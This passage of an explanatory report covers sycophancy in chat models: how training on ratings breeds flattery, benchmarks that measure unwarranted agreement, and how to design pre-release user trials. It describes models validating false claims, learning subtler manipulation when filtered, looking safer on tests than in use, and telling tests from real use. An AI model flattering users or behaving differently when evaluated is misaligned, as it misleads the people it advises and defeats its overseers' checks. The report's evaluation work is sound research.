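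Developers can also use data from Chatbot Arena to train models to do better on the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival model on a set of difficult questions from the site, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower on a separate general knowledge test (65.9%, down from 66.5%), so the improvement was specific to the kind of question it had trained on. LMArena rightly points out that a language model judged these comparisons, so they don't show how much human votes would change.

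### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Better predictions of approval help to a limited extent. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data improved the true score. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour was no better than stopping the training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a follow-up published in September 2026, used newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, some with deliberately noisy preferences. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted its results well. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in data brings a smaller gain than the last.

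Reducing the weight on ratings also helps. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from the model trained with a moderate weight, and its helpfulness fell by about 4%, compared with 16% for the model trained with a heavier weight. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

Williams and colleagues added safety examples during training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

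New raters aren't enough if they have the same weaknesses as the old ones. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had not supplied the training data, but they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Held-out raters are more likely to help if they have something users lack, such as expertise, more time or the other person's account of a quarrel.

Stronger evidence supports using signals that don't depend on approval. When Wen and colleagues trained directly on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often. This requires someone who can establish the correct answer. To test agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader that had different instructions from the training judge and notes on whether each user's claim was valid. The grader detected the unwarranted agreement that the training rubrics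 had rewarded.

Such a test also has to stay out of the selection process. Suppose it wrongly passes a sycophantic model 10% of the time. If a developer submits 20 sycophantic versions, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer who keeps revising a model until it passes is selecting for passing the test, even without using it as a reward signal.

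## Which automated tests find unwarranted agreement before release?

Developers can test a new model for unwarranted agreement before release by running offline evaluations with prompts designed to elicit such agreement. A program, a person or another language model then scores the answers.

Test results depend heavily on what tempts the model to agree. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval challenges a model's answers to factual questions, while ELEPHANT consists mostly of personal problems. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims. Only one covered subtle flattery of a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback. A model can therefore pass the best-developed tests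 and still flatter people in ways few researchers have measured.

### Does the model give way under pressure?

The simplest tests use questions with known answers. SycophancyEval, from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, includes two such tests. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, the user questions the model's answer. The score is how often the model gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

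Naveed and Fain ran both tests on their four GPT-5.4-mini personas. On the first test, the objective persona made such changes in 3.0% of cases and the hard-sycophantic persona in 9.7%. On the second, the rates were 4.2% and 15.4%. These gaps are modest, given that the hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say that the user is wrong.

Repeated challenges separated the personas much better, producing a wide gap in accuracy on a multi-turn version of TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The hard-sycophantic persona changed its answer within the first two turns on 86% of the questions, so even a short argument can expose a very compliant model.

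Tests that rely on an answer key are easy to score, but they can't show how a model will respond to questions that don't have one, such as whether a man was wrong to leave his friend waiting with a van.

Another part of SycophancyEval tests whether feedback depends on who wrote the work. The model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, once with no information about the author and once after the user says they wrote it. A judge model picks the more positive comment. If authorship makes no difference, the judge should pick each comment about half the time.

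Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini commented more positively after the user claimed authorship in 80% of comparisons that weren't ties, and the hard-sycophantic persona did so in 81%. The test therefore finds a fault in the ordinary model but can't distinguish it from a far more compliant one. It records which comment is warmer, but not how much warmer or whether the praise is false.

### Can a test detect flattery in personal advice?

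*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests for advice that have no single correct answer. Its prompts include general requests for advice and Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong. A judge model marks whether each answer validates the user, avoids direct disagreement or accepts the user's framing, and the researchers compare the results with answers written by people. On average, the 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did.

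ELEPHANT catches tactful evasion that factual tests miss, but Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise it for scoring any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's results support the criticism. Even their objective persona validated users in 50% of answers. The soft- and hard-sycophantic personas both did so in 94%, although the hard one was much more likely to endorse both sides of a conflict.

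The three-part questionnaire developed by Rehani and colleagues separates different kinds of flattery. It works with both human and automated raters, so a developer could use it to check whether an update has made a model more enthusiastic or less willing to disagree.

A test can also check for something a good answer should contain. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether each message in their conflict experiment prompted the user to consider the other person's perspective, and two experts checked 100 of the labels. Both warm and blunt answers can do well on this measure.

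### The same dispute told from both sides

A two-sided test can reveal whether a model favours the person asking, without anyone deciding who was right. Suppose a developer writes two prompts about the missed house move. In the first, the man says that he forgot after an exhausting week and that his friend is now being short with him. In the second, the friend says that he left her waiting for two hours with a van and that she was short with him afterwards. Each asks, "Was I in the wrong?" If either of them was at fault, a model that answers "no" to both has wrongly agreed with at least one of them.

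The developer repeats this with many disputes to get a score. Suppose that, out of 100 disputes, the model clears both narrators in 40, sides with the same person both times in 45, and blames both narrators in 15. Its rate of endorsing both sides is 40%.

That figure needs a comparison, because a model that decided each verdict by coin toss would clear both narrators in 25% of disputes and blame both in another 25%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives zero for random verdicts and 25 points (40 − 15) for the model in the example, which errs in the user's favour more often than against.

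The models in ELEPHANT affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases, well above the 25% expected from random judgements. Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini cleared both narrators in about 25% of Naveed and Fain's pairs. This could reflect favouritism or just inconsistent judgement, and the rate at which it blamed both narrators would help distinguish the two.

A very lenient model, which rarely thinks anyone is at fault, would also clear both sides. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by making the model choose. The researchers wrote 60 disputes from each party's point of view and gave the model both accounts, one labelled as the user's. They then swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which made four versions of each dispute. With invented numbers, the results for the missed move might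 be:

| Who is the user? | Whose account comes first? | Probability that the model sides with the man |
|---|---|---|
| The man | The man's | 85% |
| The man | The friend's | 75% |
| The friend | The man's | 35% |
| The friend | The friend's | 25% |

On average, the model sides with the man 80% of the time when he is the user and 30% when the woman is, a difference of 50 points. Going first makes a difference of only 10 points (60% against 50%). A model that didn't favour the user could still side with the friend, but its verdict wouldn't depend on who was asking.

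A model that always sides with the man passes a two-sided test because its verdicts are consistent, even if he was plainly at fault. When the model is given only one account at a time, as in ELEPHANT, each narrator may leave out damaging facts, so finding neither at fault can be a reasonable response to what each one wrote. Giving the model both accounts avoids this problem, but real users rarely include the other person's version.

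Newer models may do better on these disputes. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) extended ELEPHANT's test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, and found that it sided with both narrators less often.

### Why is a count of agreement misleading?

Automated tests can also detect unwarranted agreement with opinions by checking whether a model agrees with users on both sides. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than films. It disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it was expressing a stable preference for books. Testing only the first opinion would have made this preference look like sycophancy. On other subjects, such as cats and dogs or tea and coffee, the model agreed with both sides.

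Counting changed answers can be just as misleading. SycEval (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) counts any change of answer towards the user's view as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. The overall rate was 58.19%, according to a United Nations University summary, but that includes some corrections that a good assistant should make.

A model's overall agreement rate doesn't measure unwarranted agreement. Suppose users make 70 true claims and 30 false ones. Model A agrees with all the true claims and 10 of the false ones, while model B agrees with 50 of the true claims and all 30 false ones. Both agree 80% of the time, but model B endorses three times as many false claims and also disputes 20 true ones.

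### Separating true claims from false ones

The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used on human choices assesses the user's claim before the answer. Claims based on religion or values have their own category, so the grader doesn't have to label them true or false. It also records how open the user seems to correction and how much harm a wrong reply could do.

In one of Meta's examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months while a tenant's daughter developed breathing problems, and the tenant now plans to use multiple accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic answer treats the plan as simply sharing what happened. A good answer sympathises with the tenant but distinguishes one honest, documented review from a campaign of fake ones. The grader doesn't penalise sympathy unless it comes with support for the plan.

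The grader matches human labels 92% to 93% of the time, but it tends to flag too many answers. In the larger of the two checks, it flagged all 131 answers that people flagged, plus 24 that they didn't. Its absolute rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. This matters less when a developer compares two models, as long as the grader makes such errors about equally often with both.

Meta's test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 prompts, each written for one of 953 fictional users. The prompts cover five subjects, seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three degrees of openness to correction. In one, a student with a college application due in three days has built the essay around a doubtful statistic about housing and mental health, and asks whether the approach is right. An assistant might say yes just to be encouraging.

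When given no information about the user, the 14 models in the study wrongly agreed with 0.2% to 48% of these prompts. They wrongly agreed 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time when the user invited it. A test of only polite, open-minded questions would make most of these models look much safer than they are with a user who wants validation.

### Can a model disagree too much?

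SycoDrift contains no true claims, so a model that challenged every user would get a perfect score despite being unbearable to use. Meta's grader can flag responses that needlessly contradict a true claim, but a developer would first have to add true claims to the test set.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests for both faults together with multiple-choice questions. The user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests an answer, and a good model has to accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. One simple score is the acceptance rate for correct suggestions minus the rate for wrong ones. A model that accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones would score 70 points, while one that never changes its answer would score zero.

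A model can also be correct but cold, which FIGS scores separately from sycophancy. A language model plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to the assistant's replies, for example by repeating a request or mentioning a personal worry. A judge model then checks whether the assistant kept to the evidence and whether it acknowledged what the user had shared. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 mainly test for sycophancy and 110 for suitable acknowledgement.

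The table gives failure rates for three models from 2026, first with standard instructions and then with an instruction to put accuracy first.

| Model | Sycophantic, standard | Cold or dismissive, standard | Cold or dismissive, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were about equally sycophantic, but Grok was far more likely to ignore or dismiss what users had shared. The accuracy instruction cut Gemini's sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4% but also made it much colder. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would see a large improvement and might be surprised when ratings fell.

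Pulipaka and colleagues avoided this trade-off with another prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder, though they had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

These rates don't describe everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues made the test harder by building two candidate scenarios for each slot and preferring the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This selection also puts DeepSeek, which failed 42.3% of the sycophancy scenarios, at a disadvantage in comparisons with other models.

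In FIGS, no model failed the rule that requires it to change its mind when the user provides good evidence. Either current models do this reliably or the scenarios made it too easy.

### What changes when the assistant knows the user?

Many assistants remember earlier conversations or keep a short profile of the user, but most benchmark prompts include no such information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested its effect by placing a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before each SycoDrift prompt. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

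The table shows some of the results, averaged over medium- and high-stakes prompts.

| Model | Unwarranted agreement without a profile | With a matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |

If a developer's limit were 20%, GPT-5 Mini would pass without a profile and fail with one. Adding a profile can also reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-4o Mini agreed less than Gemini 2.5 Pro without a profile but considerably more with one.

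Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise in unwarranted agreement. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it, while conversations about a person's life raised it by about 2 points, even when that person wasn't the user in the prompt. The user's profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

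The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers' fictional users have clear, consistent preferences and each prompt exploits the user's profile. Real memories are patchier and often irrelevant to the question. Even so, a developer planning to release a model with memory has good reason to test it with memory on.

A chat assistant's behavior also depends on the product around the model. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which can bypass the consumer app's instructions and features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the interface with the app in 20-turn conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories, because researchers almost never test the chat apps that people use.

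### Simulated users and automated audits

Writing realistic conversations by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a model to simulate the user. FIGS suggests this is worthwhile, because 94% of the sycophantic failures in its conversations came after the assistant's first reply, where a single-question test would have missed them.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to test whether an assistant serves different people equally well. Each simulated user has a card describing their needs and habits, which the assistant never sees. For example, one patient may need medical terms explained, while another with the same illness wants the reasoning behind each question. The 806 tasks cover health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel.

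Deng and colleagues separately score whether the assistant did the task well, whether it met the needs the user expressed, and whether the simulated user stayed in character. They judge whether a need was met by what the assistant did, such as explaining a term on request, rather than by whether the simulated user offered praise. Scoring needs separately from task success also makes it harder for a pleasant but wrong answer to look good.

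In PersonaChatBench's tests of 20 models, strong task performance didn't guarantee that a model met users' needs. Scores also varied widely between subjects, which the averages didn't show. MiniMax M3 had the highest task score in health (62.28) but the lowest average across the five subjects compared (54.23), while Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average (80.53). PersonaChatBench doesn't test for sycophancy, however, so a developer would need another test to see how a model responds when a user's wish for reassurance conflicts with good advice.

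Automated audits search more widely. In Petri, a tool first released by Anthropic, an auditor model starts from a short scenario description and talks with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript and cites the messages supporting each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a current version, has 38 built-in scoring categories, including sycophancy the user did nothing to prompt. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic.

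An audit can find problems that nobody wrote a specific test for, but its scores are hard to interpret on their own. In Anthropic's first published results from Petri, every model scored below about 0.04 for sycophancy, where lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash was near the top of that range, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at about 0.007. On SycoDrift, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly agreed with about 44% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about 3%. Gemini did worse on both tests, but the problem looks serious only on SycoDrift. One likely reason is that Petri's scenarios cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and most give a model little opportunity to flatter anyone.

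Reassuringly, Claude also shows low rates of unwarranted agreement on a test from Meta, Anthropic's competitor. However, a Claude model wrote the SycoDrift prompts, which may have made their flaws easier for other Claude models to recognise.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging or moralising. It adds that the model, judging by its internal activity, appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but a larger effect would make good test scores less trustworthy.

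Real conversations can help show whether a test covers the right subjects. Anthropic's analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison, found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, compared with 9% overall. FIGS also found the most failures in conversations about family and friends and the fewest in science and technology. A benchmark made up mostly of factual questions would give little weight to the subjects where sycophancy is most common.

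### Do benchmark scores predict effects on people?

A poor score on a well-designed test is direct evidence that a model endorses things it shouldn't, but it is much less clear how well the score predicts harm to users. Naveed and Fain came closest to testing this. Their personas differed greatly on the benchmark, but this didn't lead to clear differences in how often people changed their opinions or how well they wrote.

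That result is only weak evidence against benchmarks, because the tasks were undemanding and the groups were small. Four versions of one model are also too few to establish a relationship, since the correlation between benchmark scores and harm would have to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With ten models, it would have to exceed about 0.63.

Experiments that compare two versions of a chatbot give some reason to expect more sycophantic models to do more harm. The more sycophantic version did less to moderate decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study and served novices worse in Bo and colleagues' study. But both studies used a version made sycophantic on purpose, so they suggest that a large increase in sycophancy can matter, but not that a model with a 10% failure rate on SycoDrift does less harm than one with a 15% rate.

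Tests with simulated users can't show whether benchmark scores predict harm to people. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the result of a test of influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. When FIGS or Petri simulates a friend, there is no real friendship for the model's answers to damage. To find out whether the scores predict harm, researchers would have to score a range of ordinary models and then measure what happens to people randomly assigned to each one.

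## How can a user trial measure consequences before release?

To learn how a new model affects people, a developer has to let people use it and measure what happens to them. An A/B test usually measures only ratings and visits. A fuller trial would also measure what people got right, what they decided and what they did afterwards.

### Why three groups?

In a simple design, researchers randomly assign people to the current model, the candidate or no AI, without telling them which model they have. The comparison between the two models matters most for the release decision, because users will keep the current model if the developer holds back the candidate.

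The group without AI shows whether either model helps at all. Suppose willingness to repair a conflict averages 4.6 points without AI, 4.2 with the current model and 4.3 with the candidate. A test of the two models alone would show an improvement, although both leave people less willing to repair the conflict than having no AI does. A model can also do worse than another without clearly harming people, as the worse of two chatbots did in the economic decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied.

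Developers can set up a control group without AI in several ways. Ibrahim and colleagues gave theirs nothing to do between the first and last surveys. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games, so that both groups had a daily task. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers had the control group read cards with one-sided arguments, to test whether a conversation influences people more than reading does. In a trial of advice about personal conflicts, a developer could ask the control group to spend the same time writing about the problem, which would separate the effect of the model's advice from the effect of stopping to think.

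People in the control group also have to stay away from their own chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the others, and were still less lonely two weeks after resuming. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02), but the experiment shows that regular users can take part in a group without AI.

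### What should the trial measure?

Participants should work on some tasks with known answers, such as estimating a tax bill, and on some problems of their own. For the latter, the developer would recruit people with an unresolved conflict, since a settled one leaves nothing to repair. They should describe the conflict before random assignment, so that the model can't influence which one they choose or how they describe it.

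Independent judges could then read each description and decide how far the participant was at fault. This matters because a candidate that makes people less willing to apologise does harm when they owe an apology, but may help when they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not include this check in their live chats. The judges would still have only the participant's account unless the other person agreed to give theirs.

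The measures differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Outcome | Possible measure | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings, and a choice of whether to use the same model for a later task | Good evidence of liking, especially if the choice has real consequences |
| Trust | The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores trust in ability and in integrity | A validated scale, but trust in a flattering model isn't a benefit |
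| Accuracy | Share of correct answers on tasks with a known solution | Strong, for tasks of that kind |
| Calibration | Average confidence minus share correct | Sound, but needs many questions |
| Willingness to repair | Cheng and colleagues' three ratings: apologising, improving the situation, changing oneself | Plausible, but not tested against real apologies |
| Behaviour | Whether the participant contacted the other person, apologised or made amends | Closest to the outcome, though people may exaggerate |

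Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A model could harm users by widening that gap, even if their accuracy stayed the same.

Some evidence supports the repair ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts, the reply that lowered these ratings also led to fewer apologies in participants' letters. A developer could also let participants send a real message at the end of the session. A few weeks later, it could ask them what they had done and, if both people consent, ask the other person too.

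Asking participants for their opinions is a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured behaviour by giving participants the chance to sign a petition, ask to see an adviser or give up part of a bonus. In the health experiments, chatbots changed people's preferences between two supplements, but neither behavioural measure differed significantly between the groups. In the finance experiments, behaviour differed too, and people who had talked to a chatbot were more likely than the control group to stake their own bonus.

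### How many people does it take?

The sample size depends on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of size d.

Cheng and colleagues' live chats can help estimate how many people a trial needs. Willingness to repair was 0.49 points lower with the affirming model (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). The width of that interval implies a standard error of about 0.135. With 400 people per group, the standard deviation must have been about 0.135 / √(2/400), or 1.9 points. The effect size d is therefore 0.49 / 1.9, or about 0.26, and a trial would need about 240 people per group to detect it.

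About 240 people per group is probably too few for a release decision. Cheng and colleagues compared a model told to approve with a model told to disapprove, while a developer usually compares two similar versions. If the real difference is a quarter as large, about 0.12 points, the trial needs 16 times as many people, or about 3,800 per group. With a difference that small, a random user of the worse model would be less willing to make amends than a random user of the better one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

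With 240 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.34 points, so a measured difference of zero would not rule out a loss more than half as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found. With 3,800 per group, the margin is about 0.09 points.

Some participants will also drop out. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of those assigned to an AI didn't finish, compared with 10% of those without one. At the higher rate, a developer would have to recruit about 4,500 people per group for 3,800 to finish. If the judges found only half of the participants at fault, a comparison limited to that half would require twice as many recruits.

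Asking participants both before and after the chat about their willingness to repair can reduce the required sample size. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first cuts the sample by 36%, from 3,800 to about 2,400. However, people who have just stated a position may be more reluctant to change it.

### Can ratings predict benefit across model versions?

No developer could run a trial of this size for every small update, but developers might learn from past trials when they can trust a rise in satisfaction ratings.

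An easy problem can lead to both a good rating and a good result, so showing that satisfied users do better than dissatisfied ones isn't enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes like this can make short-term measures overstate long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on observed correlations often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

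A developer needs to compare versions instead of users. Each randomised trial gives one pair of numbers, the change in satisfaction and the change in benefit. With enough trials, the developer can estimate

change in benefit = a + b × change in satisfaction + error.

A positive b means that versions people like more also tend to help them more, but the size of the error matters just as much. Suppose b is 0.5, a is zero, and the error is typically 0.1 points. If a new version raises satisfaction by 0.05 points, its predicted benefit is 0.025 points, but the true change could easily be anywhere from about −0.17 to +0.22. The relationship would be real but too imprecise to help decide whether to release that version.

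Chance can also make ratings and benefit look related when they aren't. Suppose a developer splits users at random into two groups and gives both the same model. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, it may give higher ratings and also report better friendships. Across many such tests, ratings and benefit will appear to rise and fall together even though no model changed. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to divide each experiment randomly in half and take the change in satisfaction from one half and the change in benefit from the other, so that the chance errors in the two measurements are independent. Random error will still make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so experiments still need to be large.

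Several early measures together may predict benefit better than satisfaction alone. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-term results into a forecast of a long-term one. They estimate from older data how the short-term measures relate to the later outcome, then apply that relationship to a new experiment.

Suppose earlier data show that the chance a friendship has recovered after eight weeks is 1 percentage point higher for each extra point of satisfaction, and 10 percentage points higher for each extra point of willingness to repair. If a candidate raises satisfaction by 0.30 points and lowers willingness by 0.12, the forecast change in the chance of recovery is 0.3 − 1.2, or −0.9 percentage points. The index therefore counts against the candidate even though its satisfaction ratings are higher.

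The forecast is valid under three assumptions. First, people must be assigned to models randomly, or as good as randomly after adjustment for their characteristics. Second, the short-term measures must together meet Prentice's condition, which requires them to capture every way the model affects the later outcome. Third, the relationship between those measures and the later outcome must be the same in the older data as in the new trial. The second assumption fails if, for example, a model gives people bad information that they act on only after the last survey. The third can fail when a developer changes how it trains its models.

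Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. With six quarters of data, their estimates came close to the programme's effects over nine years. They propose building a "library" of short-term measures that have passed such tests. Chat developers could build one for advice about relationships, health or money, but a thumbs-up is a much less obvious guide to how a friendship will turn out than current employment is to later employment.

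The same caution applies to a favourable result from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from 200 A/B tests to predict results after 63 days. The predictions matched the actual results about 95% of the time, although agreement was easy because most changes had no significant effect. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the forecast, 79% also qualified for launch on the 63-day results, and none was significantly harmful. But the forecast used early values of a measure to predict later values of the same measure. This suggests that early satisfaction could predict later satisfaction, but it doesn't show that satisfaction predicts benefit.

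Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who thought that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite. Changes to content quality were one exception they identified. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery could follow the same pattern, since it too may be more attractive at first than useful. But Facebook measured activity, so even the two-year result doesn't show whether people were better off.

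Collecting enough trial results would take years. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, a developer would need two years to collect ten results. Testing rejected candidates too would speed this up. It would also make the evidence more representative, because the released versions are the ones that already looked good.

### How can a developer detect rare harms?

Severe harms are too rare for such a trial to measure. To look for them, a developer can then offer the candidate model to a small random share of users and count dangerous conversations directly. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about 0.076% of Claude conversations. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about 76 such cases. If a new model doubled the rate, there would be about 152.

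The average rating would barely change. If 80% of ratings are positive and each of the 76 extra cases turns a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, approval would fall from 80% to 79.92%. If users rate only 2% of conversations, the developer would see one or two of those thumbs-down among 2,000 ratings. Approval might rise, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm better than average.

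If cases could be identified without error, a direct count across about 31,000 conversations per model would have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Detecting a 20% increase with the same probability would take about 570,000 conversations per model. These figures assume that conversations are independent. If a few troubled users account for many of the cases, the developer should count affected users instead, and will need more data.

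The main difficulty is that an automated classifier also flags harmless conversations, which greatly outnumber the severe ones. The table is based on the assumptions that each model has 100,000 conversations, that the classifier catches 90% of the severe ones, and that the candidate's real rate of severe conversations is twice the other model's.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Flags, current model | Flags, candidate | 95% interval for the difference | Current-model flags that are real |
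|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,068 | 1,135 | −24 to 160 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 168 | 237 | 29 to 108 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 78 | 147 | 39 to 98 | 87% |

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, its false alarms would make a doubling of severe cases hard to detect. It could also create an apparent increase. If a warmer writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the candidate would get about 100 extra flags per 100,000 harmless conversations, more than a doubling of severe cases would add.

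One solution is for trained reviewers to read every flagged conversation from both models without knowing which model wrote it. In the worst case in the table, they would read about 2,200 conversations, which is feasible for an important release. Finding out how many cases the classifier misses is harder. With the current model, it would miss about 8 of the 76 cases, and a random sample of unflagged conversations would almost never include one. The developer could instead add known severe examples to the data and check how many the classifier catches, though invented examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

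### Consent and vulnerable users

A trial that follows participants' friendships and decisions needs their informed consent, including permission for reviewers to read their conversations. People in an ordinary A/B test, by contrast, often don't know they are in one. The trial can conceal which model participants have, provided that they know about the concealment and get an explanation at the end. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which used fictitious charities, investment funds and supplements, participants finished with an explanatory video and a compulsory quiz on it.

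The Google DeepMind researchers consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured small, low-stakes effects as a warning of larger ones. A release trial faces a similar limit. A developer can reasonably test a candidate that it believes may be better than the current model, but it shouldn't give people a deliberately flattering model to see whether they lose their friends. The advice can also affect people who haven't agreed to take part, such as the friend left waiting with a van, and it may affect her as much as the man who asked for it.

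Excluding vulnerable users protects them during the trial, but the developer then won't know how the model will treat them after release. Some will take part even if the trial tries to exclude them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. At that rate, if 480 people each had 12 conversations, about 19 conversations would show such signs. A responsible trial would therefore need trained staff to watch for people in distress, a way to refer them to human help, and rules for stopping early. A developer could begin with simulated users and clinical experts, and include people at higher risk only with close supervision and after the model had done well with others.

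### Has any developer run such a trial?

The closest published example is an experiment with 610 people, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read flashcards. The experiment compared versions of Gemini 3 Pro with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured changes in opinion, donations and willingness to sign a petition. An ethics committee staffed by outside academics approved it.

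Both models influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures. The difference between the new and old models wasn't statistically significant, and the results were well below Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. The company counted this among the evidence that the new model was acceptable to deploy. But the experiment spread 421 people across several model versions, so it could have missed a modest difference.

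This shows that a developer can compare a candidate model, an older model and no AI as part of a release process. But the chatbots were instructed to persuade people and could use manipulative techniques, so the experiment measured what the model could do if someone misused it, not whether ordinary users would like advice that served them badly. The published description also doesn't include a follow-up weeks later.

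The larger study, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, supports measuring effects on people directly and in more than one country. In conversations about public policy, models told to use manipulative techniques did so in 30.3% of their messages, compared with 8.8% for models given only a goal, but the two had similar effects on people. Counting manipulative messages was therefore a poor way to estimate their influence. Results from India differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

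Other trials have come after release. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents the company's month-long experiment with MIT as research into how people use chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute studied advice from GPT-4o when the model was already in wide use. No developer or institute appears to have published a trial that checked users' satisfaction against what happened to them and used the result to decide whether to release a model.

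### How long can a release wait?

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each participant costs $50, a three-group trial costs about $43,000 with 285 recruits per group and about $675,000 with 4,500 per group. Staff, judges and reviewers would cost extra.

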